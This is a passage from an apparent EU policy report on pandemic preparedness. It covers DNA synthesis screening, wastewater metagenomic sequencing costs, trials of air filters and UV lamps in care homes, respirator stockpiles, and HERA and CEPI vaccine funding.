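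A strict European law might also send customers to cheaper suppliers abroad. Conditions on buyers can limit this, because they apply wherever the DNA comes from. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins expects access to the US market to spread screening in the same way. The EU could attach a similar condition to Horizon Europe grants. This would cost much less than subsidising suppliers and would also reach companies outside the EU. The condition would not affect buyers who don't need a grant, and they may include the people screening is meant to stop.

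Gronvall considers screening necessary but "only one of many tools", because people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. She would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

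## Wastewater sequencing and clean indoor air

Synthesis screening can't stop an attacker who already has a live virus, and it has no effect on epidemics that start in nature. Sequencing sewage and cleaning indoor air can help against both, because neither depends on knowing the pathogen in advance. Sewage sequencing can detect very rare infections, but reliable detection is expensive, and nobody has settled how to respond to an alarm. The physics of clean air is simple, but trials in real buildings have so far shown little or no benefit.

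### Finding a virus nobody is looking for

Most wastewater programmes use PCR, a test that copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but it detects only its target and can miss a new strain. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives the example of clade Ib, a strain of mpox. The outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared in August 2024.

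Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. A treatment plant typically collects a sewage sample over 24 hours. A laboratory concentrates the virus particles, extracts their RNA or DNA and puts it through a sequencer, which can produce billions of short "reads", each perhaps 150 letters long. Software compares the reads with known genomes. Most reads come from bacteria in the gut and the sewer.

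The largest such effort is CASPER, a US network of university laboratories and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Between December 2023 and December 2025 it sequenced 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that samples are usually sequenced to a depth of about a billion read pairs, where each pair is one fragment read from both ends.

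To find modified viruses, SecureBio looks for sequencing reads in which one part matches a known virus and the rest doesn't, because many ways of modifying a virus leave such a junction. Software then pieces together the neighbouring reads to show the inserted sequence. This method suits the most likely attack, a modified version of a known virus, but it would miss a natural virus unlike anything in the databases. To catch that, analysts can look for sequences that become more common week after week, but the mix of microbes in sewage also changes for harmless reasons.

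### From infected people to genetic reads

Wastewater sequencing can detect a virus earlier when a larger share of the reads comes from that virus. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this share in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by combining sequencing data from treatment plants with local infection rates. For a week when 1% of people catch SARS-CoV-2, the most favourable data give a share of 240 reads per billion.

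Suppose a similar virus is spreading in a city of a million people. If 1% of them catch it in a given week, a billion reads will include about 240 from the virus. If 0.1% catch it, there will be about 24. Adding up the weeks gives a simple formula:

virus reads so far = reads per week × 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ × percentage of people infected so far

Grimm and colleagues' cost estimates assume that an alarm requires 100 virus reads. The laboratory needs 100 ÷ (2.4 × 10⁻⁷), or about 420 million, total reads a week to collect them by the time 1% of the city (10,000 people) has caught the virus. The full model gives 430 million. Raising the alarm at 0.01%, or 100 people, requires 100 times as many total reads.

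The next table shows how much the cost of laboratory processing and sequencing for one site varies between three sets of US data.

| Source of the sewage | Virus reads per billion at 1% weekly infections | Reads per week to detect at 1% infected | Yearly cost, detection at 1% | Yearly cost, detection at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 240 | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
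| Southern California | about 60 | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 0.4 | 260 billion | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 600. Grimm and colleagues suspect differences in the sewers, such as how much stormwater enters them, and in laboratory methods. A European city therefore can't base its budget on an American average. At Southern California prices, one site in each of the EU's 27 capitals would cost about $7 million a year in total for detection at 1% and $212 million for detection at 0.01%.

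The cost also depends on the type of virus. Detecting norovirus, which spreads through faeces, at 1% costs at most $141,000 a year in any of the three places. Influenza is much harder to detect. SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) estimated that flagging a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2% of people had caught it would typically take three runs a week on one of the largest sequencing machines, or roughly 75 billion read pairs a week. At NAO's price of just under $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of what it had assumed two years earlier, the sequencing would cost a little under $4 million a year.

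Even 100 virus reads may provide little evidence of inserted genetic material. The SARS-CoV-2 genome has about 30,000 letters, and a read pair covers about 300 of them, so only about one pair in 100 would cross any given junction between original and inserted material. An alarm that relied on a single junction would therefore depend on about one read pair.

### Cheaper and richer samples

Laboratories can raise the virus's share with hybrid capture, which uses molecular probes to pull chosen viruses out of the sample. A commercial panel for about 40 respiratory viruses lowered Grimm and colleagues' estimated cost of detecting a SARS-CoV-2-like virus at 0.01% from $1.98 million to $69,100 in Northern California, and from $7.87 million to $287,000 in Southern California. But the probes work only on viruses that resemble those on the panel, so the cheaper method is no longer pathogen-agnostic.

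*Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* (Child, Airey and colleagues, 2023) similarly found in Britain that untargeted sequencing was too insensitive to track variants and that enrichment helped. In *Testing wastewater for public health*, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, proposes using untargeted sequencing to find unexpected pathogens and targeted sequencing for high-priority ones.

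Another option is to sample people directly. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* modelled a programme that collects swabs from volunteers in places such as train stations and sequences them together. In the model, this was 10 to 100 times as sensitive as wastewater sampling for a virus like SARS-CoV-2. Swabs contain far fewer irrelevant bacteria than wastewater, but someone has to collect them in person. SecureBio's programme in Boston had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026.

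*New preprint* (McLaren, 2026) describes work with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on sequencing waste from aircraft toilets. This waste comes from long-distance travellers, who can carry a new virus between continents. In the early results, human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads than in city sewage. Starting with a few large airports could cost the EU less than starting with hundreds of treatment plants.

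### Real detections, false alarms and delays

SecureBio (2026) reports that the CASPER network detected measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people, and had made 21 measles detections by March. SecureBio acknowledges that the network's sensitivity can't be calculated from these detections, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed.

Some alarms correctly identify a sequence that has a harmless source. The junction search flagged an engineered cytomegalovirus that came from vaccine development at one of the sites. It has also picked up fragments of HIV that laboratories use to carry genes. Mumps genes found downstream of an international airport matched a vaccine strain that the United States doesn't use, so they probably came from a traveller who had recently been vaccinated.

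With this much data, even a low error rate produces many false positives for experts to check. CASPER has produced about 1.3 trillion reads. If software wrongly flagged one read in 100 million, experts would have 13,000 to examine. SecureBio now uses frontier AI models, equipped with a database search tool and a set of criteria, to resolve the clear cases among flagged reads. This has cut the human workload by about 80%, which would leave 2,600 reads in this example.

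Reporting results quickly matters as much as sequencing deeply. CASPER's fastest time from collecting a sample to notifying a health department is seven days, during which a virus that doubles every three days grows fivefold. SecureBio thinks three days is possible with heavy investment. Saving four days would help as much as doing 2.5 times more sequencing, because the virus grows by that factor in four days.

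A health department then has to decide how to respond. In 2013 Israel found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat and began mass oral vaccination before any child was paralysed. Israel knew the virus and had a vaccine. If an unfamiliar engineered sequence turned up in the sewage of a city of a million people, there would be no known patient, no test and no vaccine, and closing schools because of a few sequencing reads would be hard to justify. Authorities could agree in advance on smaller steps that would cost little if the alarm proved false: sequence the sample again, test neighbouring plants, design a PCR test, then look for the virus in stored hospital samples.

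The benefit of sequencing also depends on how soon the disease makes people seriously ill. By the time 10,000 people in one city have caught a virus as severe as SARS-CoV-2, hospitals will probably have noticed. NAO worries more about a "stealth" pathogen, such as a faster-spreading HIV, that infects a large part of the population before anyone falls seriously ill. Doctors would be unlikely to spot it early, so sequencing could detect it months or years sooner.

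### What the EU monitors now

The EU already has a legal basis for testing sewage, though not for looking for unknown viruses. Its revised Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of Urban Wastewater Directive came into force on 1 January* (2025). Article 17 of the directive requires member states to set up a system in which health and water authorities jointly decide what to monitor, where, how often and who pays. It lists SARS-CoV-2, poliovirus, influenza and "emerging pathogens" only as examples, so a country could apparently comply by running PCR tests for the first three without sequencing anything.

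The duty becomes firmer once a national authority declares an emergency. The country must then monitor the relevant pathogen in sewage that represents its whole population, provided the pathogen appears there. But an early-warning system has to be running before the declaration.

The EU Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive's rules on antibiotic resistance could help fund wastewater sequencing for viruses. Cities with a sewage load equivalent to 100,000 people or more will have to monitor resistance, using a method that the Commission was due to set by July 2026. Sequencers that read resistance genes can also read viruses, although the two need different sample preparation. So far, few countries use sequencing to monitor resistance in wastewater. In a 2024 survey of 27 European countries, 11 had a working monitoring system, and most relied on growing bacteria or on PCR.

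Several EU projects aim to make national systems more alike. The HERA-funded EU-WISH brings together 62 institutions from 26 member states, according to the Robert Koch Institute's *International Project EU-WISH* (2025). Statens Serum Institut's *EU-WISH* notes that countries differ in how well they can detect even SARS-CoV-2. The Commission has also run a public dashboard of pathogen trends since January 2025, according to Water News Europe's *Dashboard for European wastewater surveillance launched*. Many national programmes have been temporary projects. The directive does not bind the United Kingdom.

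The main obstacle to untargeted sequencing is the lack of a regular buyer. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) reports growing recognition of its value inside and outside the US government, yet philanthropy pays for much of CASPER. In the EU, a water company has no reason to pay for national security, and a health ministry would be paying every year for a warning system that may never raise an alarm. There is also no standard method, and results can differ 600-fold.

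A two-year trial in perhaps ten European cities could show whether the system deserves permanent funding. Analysts would remove measles, influenza and other familiar viruses from their reference databases, so that the software had to detect them as if they were new. They would compare the dates of the alarms with hospital records and count the missed outbreaks and false alarms. The directive requires the Commission to evaluate mandatory monitoring of specific health risks by the end of 2033, and a trial that started in 2027 would produce results well before then.

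### Four ways to clean the air

Sequencing warns of an epidemic, but clean air could slow one that nobody has noticed. People with respiratory infections breathe out tiny particles that can float for hours. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. Filtration passes the air through a dense material, and a high-efficiency (HEPA) filter captures more than 99.9% of very small particles. Upper-room ultraviolet lamps shine across the space above people's heads and inactivate viruses as the air circulates. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, 222 nanometres, and can shine on the part of the room where people are.

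Engineers compare these methods in equivalent air changes per hour. One air change per hour means the room receives its own volume of clean air in an hour. In a lounge of 100 cubic metres, a filter that delivers 150 cubic metres of clean air an hour provides 1.5 air changes per hour. A lamp is rated the same if it inactivates virus as quickly as that filter removes it.

The Wells-Riley model turns air changes into a risk of infection. It measures infectious particles in quanta, where one quantum is the dose that would infect 63% of the people who inhaled it. The risk to each person is:

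P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

*I* is the number of infectious people, *q* the quanta each gives off per hour, *p* the air another person breathes per hour, *t* the time in hours and *Q* the clean air supplied per hour.

Suppose one infectious resident of a care home spends six hours in that lounge with ten others. The resident gives off 10 quanta an hour, the others each breathe 0.5 cubic metres of air an hour, and ventilation supplies 100 cubic metres an hour (one air change). The exponent is 1 × 10 × 0.5 × 6 ÷ 100 = 0.3, so each person's risk is 26%, and two or three of the ten will probably catch the virus. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a resident who gives off ten times as many quanta.

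| Measure in the lounge | Air changes per hour | Risk at 10 quanta an hour | Risk at 100 quanta an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation only | 1 | 26% | 95% |
| Small filter, on a fifth of the time | 1, or 2.5 when on | 23% | 93% |
| Small filter, always on | 2.5 | 11% | 70% |
| Enough filters for five air changes | 5 | 6% | 45% |
| Upper-room UV worth ten air changes | 11 | 3% | 24% |
| Ventilation only, but the others wear respirators that remove 90% of particles | 1 | 3% | 26% |

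The model assumes that air mixes evenly, but someone sitting next to the infectious resident inhales far more virus than the average person in the room, and a filter across the room helps that person least. The model also leaves out infections that people catch in other rooms or by touch.

### Trials in care homes

The largest trial of air filters in care homes found no benefit. Researchers gave portable HEPA filters to 47 English care homes for one winter and compared them with 44 homes without filters, studying 1,158 residents in total. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* (July 2026) reports no difference between the two groups in respiratory infections, hospital admissions, antibiotic prescriptions or staff sickness. Alastair Hay, who led the trial, advises homes not to rely on the filters and estimates that English homes could save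 £30 million a year by not buying them. Hunter and Brainard (2026), in *Air filters don’t stop you catching infectious respiratory diseases, landmark study indicates*, point out that researchers had rarely tested such devices against actual infections before.

Air-quality scientists dispute that the trial tested adequate filtration. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech each calculate that the filters provided only one or two air changes an hour, while the CDC recommends five. Staff mostly used the lowest setting because of the noise, and one resident switched off the nearest filter to save electricity. The researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters ran at least 20% of the time. Their paper mentions low adherence, although the university's press release describes compliance as high.

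The worked example supports this criticism. A small filter cuts the risk in the lounge by more than half if it runs constantly, but by only a tenth if it runs a fifth of the time. A reduction of a tenth would be hard to detect in any trial, especially when residents also catch viruses from the staff who wash and feed them. Nobody measured the air in the homes, so the trial can't show whether the filters failed to clean it or whether the infections spread in other ways.

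Hay's result still matters to buyers. He describes it as an estimate of what filters do in real homes, with all their difficulties, so a care home manager who orders the same devices should expect the same result. If people switch off a filter because it is noisy, the problem is its design, and better instructions probably won't fix it. The trial is weaker evidence about schools and offices, or about a deadly pandemic in which people might tolerate the noise. However, the University of Bristol cites two reviews that also found no benefit from portable filters in homes and offices.

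Ultraviolet light has done slightly better. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues) tested UV devices in the shared spaces of four Australian care homes. The researchers divided each home into two zones and alternated which zone had its devices switched on over 110 weeks. Residents had 248 infections with the devices off and 227 with them on. That is a 9% lower rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% lower to 9% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

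A further analysis of infections per week found a statistically significant 12% reduction. The researchers added this analysis after the trial had run longer than planned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as a reason to use the technology. If the 9% reduction is real, a home with 100 occupied beds would avoid about eight of its 87 infections a year. The devices did not cover bedrooms, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, a trial would need to record about 2,800 infections, roughly six times as many as this one did, and more still because infections cluster within homes.

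More results should come from a French trial in nursing homes, which planned to enrol 1,200 residents and finish in June 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Efficacy of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation Devices to Reduce Respiratory Infections*. Canadian hospitals also plan to test a much stronger upper-room device. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026), a press release from the coalition behind the project, cites laboratory results equivalent to between 216 and 1,994 air changes an hour, compared with 8 to 12 for the best earlier device in the same laboratory. The top figure would require all the air in the room to reach the lamps about every two seconds, so it may partly reflect where the researchers released the microbes. Rates this high would also add little in the example lounge, where ten extra air changes already reduce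 the risk to 3%.

A trial that measures the air as well as infections would settle whether air cleaning reduces infections in care homes. Researchers would install quiet equipment that provides at least five air changes an hour, including in bedrooms, and use sensors to confirm that it stays on. If infections still didn't fall, governments could stop paying for air cleaning in care homes. Schools need their own trial, because children share a room for hours but don't need close personal care, such as washing, as care home residents do. Until there are results, few landlords or employers will buy the equipment, because much of the benefit goes to others.

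### Far-UVC: skin, eyes and ozone

Far-UVC lamps could avoid some of the filters' problems, because they are silent and treat the air between people. Conventional germicidal lamps, at 254 nanometres, can burn skin and eyes, so installers keep the light above head height or inside a casing. Proteins absorb far-UVC light, at 222 nanometres, so strongly that very little passes through the dead outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye. Short-term studies have been reassuring, but there is no evidence yet on people exposed for decades.

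Safety limits for ultraviolet lamps differ widely between the US and Europe. In 2022 ACGIH, a US body that recommends workplace limits, raised its eight-hour limit for the eyes to 161 millijoules per square centimetre. The 2004 guidelines of ICNIRP, an international commission on radiation safety, allow about 23, and EU workplace law follows the same approach. A lamp that meets the American limit may therefore have to deliver a seventh of the dose in Europe, which would make it correspondingly less effective against viruses.

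Ozone is a more immediate concern. Far-UVC light produces it by splitting oxygen molecules. Ozone irritates the lungs and reacts with vapours from cleaning products to form other pollutants. Ventilation removes it, but the lamps are most useful where ventilation is poor. Anyone who installs them should measure ozone levels and use the lamps to supplement ventilation.

Evidence on whether far-UVC lamps reduce infections depends heavily on one Canadian trial. In *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, Nix, Meeker and colleagues planned to compare the lamps with identical-looking placebo lamps in care homes, so that neither staff nor residents would know which they had. This design is stricter than that of the English or Australian trial. Research Nova Scotia (2023) added C$1.1 million for a further phase, in which the team also planned to monitor ozone. The trial ended in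 May 2025, but the team had posted no results by January 2026. A clear reduction in infections would justify larger trials and long-term checks on skin and eyes. If there is no reduction, the first question will be how much light reached the air.

### Stockpiled respirators

The simplest of these barriers is the respirator, a tight-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer inhales. In the example lounge, a respirator that removes 90% of particles protects its wearer as much as a tenfold increase in ventilation would. Respirators also work at close range, outdoors and on buses, and governments can buy them before anyone knows what the next pathogen will be.

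Stockpiling respirators for essential workers would cost little compared with most pandemic spending. Buying a €30 reusable respirator for each of two million people who keep a country's hospitals, power, water and food supply running would cost €60 million, plus storage and replacement filters. Those workers could then keep working during the months before a vaccine arrives.

Respirators protect only people who wear them properly. Air leaks in around a beard or a poor fit, and many people find them uncomfortable over a whole shift. Stockpiles are also hard to maintain in years without an emergency, because the materials age and finance ministries see an easy saving. Before buying millions, a government could give several reusable models to nurses, bus drivers and power-station staff for one winter, measure the leaks and record how many hours people wear them. This would cost far less than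 a trial that counts infections, and it would show which model to stockpile.

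## HERA and CEPI: paying for vaccines and drugs before an outbreak

Respirators can protect people in the first months of a pandemic, but a lasting defence usually needs vaccines and drugs. Companies rarely develop these for diseases that may never spread. Two public funders, HERA and CEPI, try to get them developed anyway. HERA is the European Commission's department for preparing for health emergencies, and CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is an international fund in Oslo.

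### Why companies wait for the outbreak

Suppose a company would have to spend €200 million to develop a vaccine that has a 50% chance of working. There is a 10% chance of an outbreak in which a working vaccine would earn the company €1 billion. The company's expected earnings are 0.5 × 0.1 × €1 billion = €50 million, so it would lose €150 million on average and doesn't develop the vaccine. If a working vaccine would prevent €10 billion of harm in an outbreak, the expected benefit to society of developing it is €500 million, or 2.5 times the development cost.

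Push funding pays for research in advance. A grant of €150 million would let the company break even, but taxpayers lose the money if the vaccine fails. With pull funding, the funder promises to pay the developer or buy the product once it exists. A promise to pay €300 million for an approved vaccine, whether or not an outbreak comes, also costs taxpayers €150 million on average, but they pay nothing if the vaccine fails. However, the company must first find €200 million itself, which many small firms can't do, and it must trust a future government to keep the promise.

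Funders often combine push and pull funding. In 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine. CEPI provided push funding of up to $8.6 million for a vaccine from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, according to Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026), and up to $58.5 million for one from Moderna, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, added up to $40 million, partly as pull funding, to pay for early access to trial doses and encourage later purchases of approved ones.

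### What HERA has bought

HERA started work in 2021. The Commission drew about €6 billion for it from existing health, research and civil protection programmes. From 2014 to 2020, the EU had allocated only €5.4 million in total to preparing for health crises.

Most of the figures below come from the European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations of the Health Emergency Preparedness* (2025). The figures on stockpile spending come from the European Court of Auditors' *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism's rescEU reserve* (2026). Those on influenza contracts come from WAM's *EU invests €225 million to deliver next-generation influenza vaccines* (2026), and those on the purchase of vaccines against RSV, a common respiratory virus, come from The Brussels Times' *EU signs deal for 24 million RSV vaccine doses ahead of winter* (2026).

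| Tool | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU FAB (reserved factory capacity) | €160 million a year | Six sites on standby, able to make up to 325 million vaccine doses a year |
| Stockpiles | €1.27 billion committed in 2022 and 2023 | Antidotes, antibiotics, vaccines and protective equipment |
| HERA Invest (finance for small and medium-sized firms) | €100 million | First deals on new antimicrobials and on countermeasures to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
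| Influenza vaccine development | €225 million | Contracts lasting 98 months |
| Joint procurement | Participating countries pay | Supplies against COVID-19, mpox, bird flu and diphtheria; access to 24 million RSV doses |
| Revenue guarantee for antibiotics | Participating countries would pay | No agreement with a producer by March 2025 |

EU FAB works like an insurance policy. The EU pays about 49 cents a year for each dose the factories could make. At full output, they could make two doses each for about 36% of the EU's 450 million people within a year. But the factories are useful only if there is a vaccine for them to make. The EU had also not activated HERA's emergency powers by the time of the Commission's review, so there is no record of how the system performs in a declared EU emergency.

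Joint procurement helps countries avoid bidding against each other, but it may give companies little reason to develop something new. The RSV contract has no minimum purchase, so Moderna isn't guaranteed any sales under it. An advance purchase agreement offers more certainty, because the buyer commits money before regulators have approved the vaccine. The Commission's health department negotiated such agreements for COVID-19 vaccines, and HERA later took over the work. The pandemic had already begun when the first agreements were negotiated, so demand was obvious, but it is harder to persuade governments to sign one for a disease that nobody has caught.

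The antibiotic scheme is HERA's main attempt at a pull incentive outside an emergency. HERA and 23 member states want to guarantee producers a yearly income for keeping rarely used antibiotics on the market and delivering orders within 24 hours. If no producer accepts the offer, it costs taxpayers almost nothing but secures no antibiotics, and the states would probably have to offer more money or easier terms.

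For influenza, HERA chose push funding, paying companies to take vaccines through clinical trials, including some that people could take through the nose or by skin patch. The contracts will run until 2034, well after the current EU budget ends, so HERA can make long-term commitments.

HERA acted fastest when a suitable vaccine already existed. During the 2022 mpox outbreak in Europe, it bought vaccines and donated them to affected countries. This was the first time the EU had used its own budget to do so. In 2024 the Commission also bought and donated vaccines for Africa, and coordinated donations from member states.

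### Stockpiles need money every year

HERA's stockpiles belong to rescEU, the EU's shared reserve of emergency equipment. The European Court of Auditors found that all the national authorities it visited were ready to send supplies within 12 hours, but it criticised the planning. The stockpile money came from NextGenerationEU, a temporary pandemic recovery fund that the Commission had to commit by the end of 2023. In 2022, countries applied for much less than was available, and the Commission suggested that they ask for more. One raised its budget by €86 million (55%) and another by €63 million (113%). Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a reason to buy more equipment, but the auditors concluded that the call for applications was aimed at using up the money.

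The projects' plans covered upkeep only until September 2026. In December 2025 the Commission let them continue until as late as the end of 2028, but by March 2026 it had not settled who would pay for maintenance until the next EU budget begins. The country that runs one stockpile says storage alone would cost €10 million, and full maintenance, including replacing perishable items, up to €68 million. Without that money, some of the antidotes and vaccines will expire. A funder that buys a stockpile should therefore budget from the start for replacing items that expire.

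### CEPI's plan for a vaccine in 100 days

CEPI co-founded COVAX, which delivered almost two billion COVID-19 vaccine doses to 146 countries, according to CEPI's *Our impact*. CEPI now promotes the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having safe, effective and accessible vaccines, drugs and tests ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat.

A hundred days is fast for developing a vaccine, but an outbreak that starts with ten cases and doubles every ten days reaches about 10,000 cases in that time. Earlier detection, for example through wastewater sequencing, would let vaccine development start sooner.

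CEPI hopes to save time by using vaccine platforms, which are standard delivery systems that developers can adapt to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions they carry. Oxford's platform, ChAdOx1, is a chimpanzee virus altered so that it can't multiply in people. It carries the gene for a protein from the target virus into human cells, which make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Moderna delivers the instructions as mRNA instead. Because the carrier stays the same, the factory can reuse most of its process, and regulators already have safety data from earlier vaccines. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute made trial doses within two weeks of receiving the materials.

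CEPI also prepares for whole families of viruses, because nobody knows which virus will cause the next outbreak. Related viruses often have similar proteins, so laboratory tests and vaccine designs for one can help with another. The same preparation would also help against a modified version of a known virus, though less against a virus that resembles no known family.

AI could speed up vaccine design by predicting the shape of a viral protein and suggesting changes that keep it in the form antibodies need to recognise. *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, from IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the 100 Days Mission, lists AI among the advances that could shorten development. But design is already one of the shortest steps, and took Moderna only 36 hours for its COVID-19 vaccine. AI could probably save more time before an outbreak, by helping researchers prepare designs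 for many viruses in each family, though trials would still take most of the time. The same tools may also be dual use, and CEPI's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* describes a biosecurity strategy, first drawn up in 2024, for emerging risks in vaccine research.

Europe contributes money and science to CEPI. The EU has had a research partnership with it since 2019, HERA supports its work, and Oxford developed the leading Bundibugyo vaccine. CEPI's contracts require fair access to the vaccines it funds, so paying into it doesn't reserve doses for Europeans. EU FAB reserves production capacity for Europe but needs vaccine designs like those CEPI pays for, so the two investments complement each other.

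### Four days in Uganda, 197 in Congo

Uganda confirmed an outbreak of Sudan virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, on January 30, 2025. Four days later, doctors gave the first doses in a vaccine trial. RTTNews' *WHO Launches Ebola Vaccine Trial In Uganda* (2025) lists CEPI and HERA among the funders. The developer, IAVI, had begun the vaccine's first safety trial in 2023 and already had doses in Uganda (IAVI, 2025).

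Vaccine trials took much longer to start in the Bundibugyo outbreak, because no vaccine against the virus had yet been tested in people. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on May 17, 2026. CEPI activated its networks of laboratories, trial centres and manufacturers within three days. Volunteers first received Oxford's vaccine within 12 weeks and Moderna's in 13. Vaccines of the same type as Oxford's had taken twice as long to reach that stage in the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic.

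These were safety trials in healthy volunteers, far from the outbreak. On November 30, which was 197 days after the WHO's declaration, the Oxford vaccine entered a trial to test whether it prevents disease, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the more common Ebola virus, had been in the same trial since October. Nobody yet knows whether either vaccine protects against Bundibugyo.

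Congo had more than 2,500 confirmed Ebola cases when the Oxford vaccine safety trial gave its first dose in July, according to Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. By November 30, the country had over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses by mid-July, some 20 weeks before the efficacy trial began, so a shortage of doses doesn't explain the wait. CEPI describes other obstacles. Researchers had almost no data on Bundibugyo from the fast platforms and no quick way to measure immune responses to it. Cross-border agreements and transport problems delayed their use of blood samples from survivors. Violence in eastern Congo has also made the outbreak harder to contain. CEPI was appealing for donations when it published this account, so it had reason to stress the gaps, but the gaps are consistent with the contrast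 with Uganda. Governments could negotiate sample agreements before an outbreak for very little money.

Whoever owns the stored doses also decides who gets them. When Ethiopia had its first Marburg virus outbreak in 2025, it had to ask the US government for an experimental vaccine because the US agency BARDA had paid for it. The US government agreed, and the Sabin Vaccine Institute (2025) sent more than 640 doses for a trial. Europe would have more control over such decisions if it paid for experimental vaccines and stored doses itself.

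A successful vaccine still has to be affordable. WFTV's *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026) quotes the medical charity MSF, which wants prices to cover manufacturing costs "plus a reasonable profit margin". Low prices help patients but weaken the incentive to develop the next vaccine, so funders who want both low prices and new vaccines have to pay more of the development cost through push funding.

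Investment in developing vaccines and drugs before an outbreak is falling, according to a January report summarised in Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). The report also found that the 100-day target is out of reach in many areas and that a few funders provide much of the money.

### Independence, money and overlap

In 2023, the European Parliament called for HERA to become an independent EU agency with enough money and closer parliamentary scrutiny. In February 2025, twelve member states asked the European Commission to keep HERA's structure unchanged. The Commission argues that, as an internal department, HERA can move staff quickly in a crisis, take part in urgent decisions and draw on experts in research, industry and trade. An independent agency would also need its own staff to manage grants, because EU rules don't let one agency use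 another to spend its budget. These are good practical reasons to keep HERA inside the Commission, and independence alone wouldn't give it more money.

The complaint about money is stronger, because HERA has no budget line of its own and depends on programmes whose rules and priorities were set for other purposes. HERA often learns exactly what it needs to buy only late in a product's development, which fits badly with how those programmes plan. A revision of the EU budget then cut two of them, with most of the reduction due in 2027. In its review, the Commission accepted that preparedness spending may need to work like insurance, but left the question of a dedicated fund to the next budget.

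HERA also overlaps with other EU bodies. In 2021 the Commission said that HERA would complement existing agencies, not duplicate them, according to Citeline's *EU Launches New Response Body To Tackle Future Health Emergencies*. Three years later, Eunews (2024) reported that the Court of Auditors had found that HERA partly duplicated the work of the EU's disease control centre (ECDC) and medicines agency (EMA). The Commission replies that HERA has signed working arrangements with both, but its own review still found confusion over who does what, as well as duplicate data collection.

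The review provides limited evidence of HERA's performance because the Commission was assessing its own department, the surveys produced only 117 usable responses, and HERA had never operated in a declared EU health emergency.

### Health money after 2027

In July 2025 the Commission proposed combining health-emergency funding with civil protection, which covers disasters such as floods and wildfires. The new programme would have €10.7 billion for 2028–2034, or €9.5 billion in 2025 prices. The current equivalent is about €5.3 billion, with €3.6 billion for civil protection and €1.7 billion for health crises. The health figure leaves out 2026 and 2027, so the actual increase is somewhat smaller than the difference between these totals.

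The European Court of Auditors' *Stellungnahme 06/2026* (2026), a formal opinion on the proposal, accepts that a merger could make funding more flexible and reduce paperwork. But the Commission provided no cost analysis to justify €10.7 billion and didn't say how much would go to health. The proposal has 20 articles specifically on civil protection and one on health emergencies, and it doesn't explain how the two would work together. The Commission told the auditors that it couldn't predict health needs so far ahead, but they replied that existing laws make the main types of activity predictable.

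The merger would also leave health-emergency money split across three programmes. EU4Health, the current health programme, would end. Horizon Europe would pay for early research, a new European Competitiveness Fund for later development and supply chains, and the merged programme for stockpiles and emergency operations. A vaccine developer might therefore still have to deal with all three.

The auditors are also wary of the plan to pay most grants for agreed results instead of refunding actual costs. This could suit vaccine development, where a funder might pay once a trial is complete. But if several programmes fund similar work and actual costs aren't checked, the EU could pay twice for the same work.

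BILL's *Union Civil Protection Mechanism and Union support for health emergency preparedness*, an automated legislative tracker, showed the Parliament and member states still negotiating in November 2026. The auditors suggest reserving a minimum amount for prevention and preparedness to make funding more predictable. That money could still go to firefighting planes instead of vaccines, because both count as preparedness and wildfires return every summer, while a pandemic may not come for decades. Negotiators could protect vaccine funding more reliably by reserving a minimum specifically for health emergencies.

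## The EU's cyber spending and its 2026 action plan on AI

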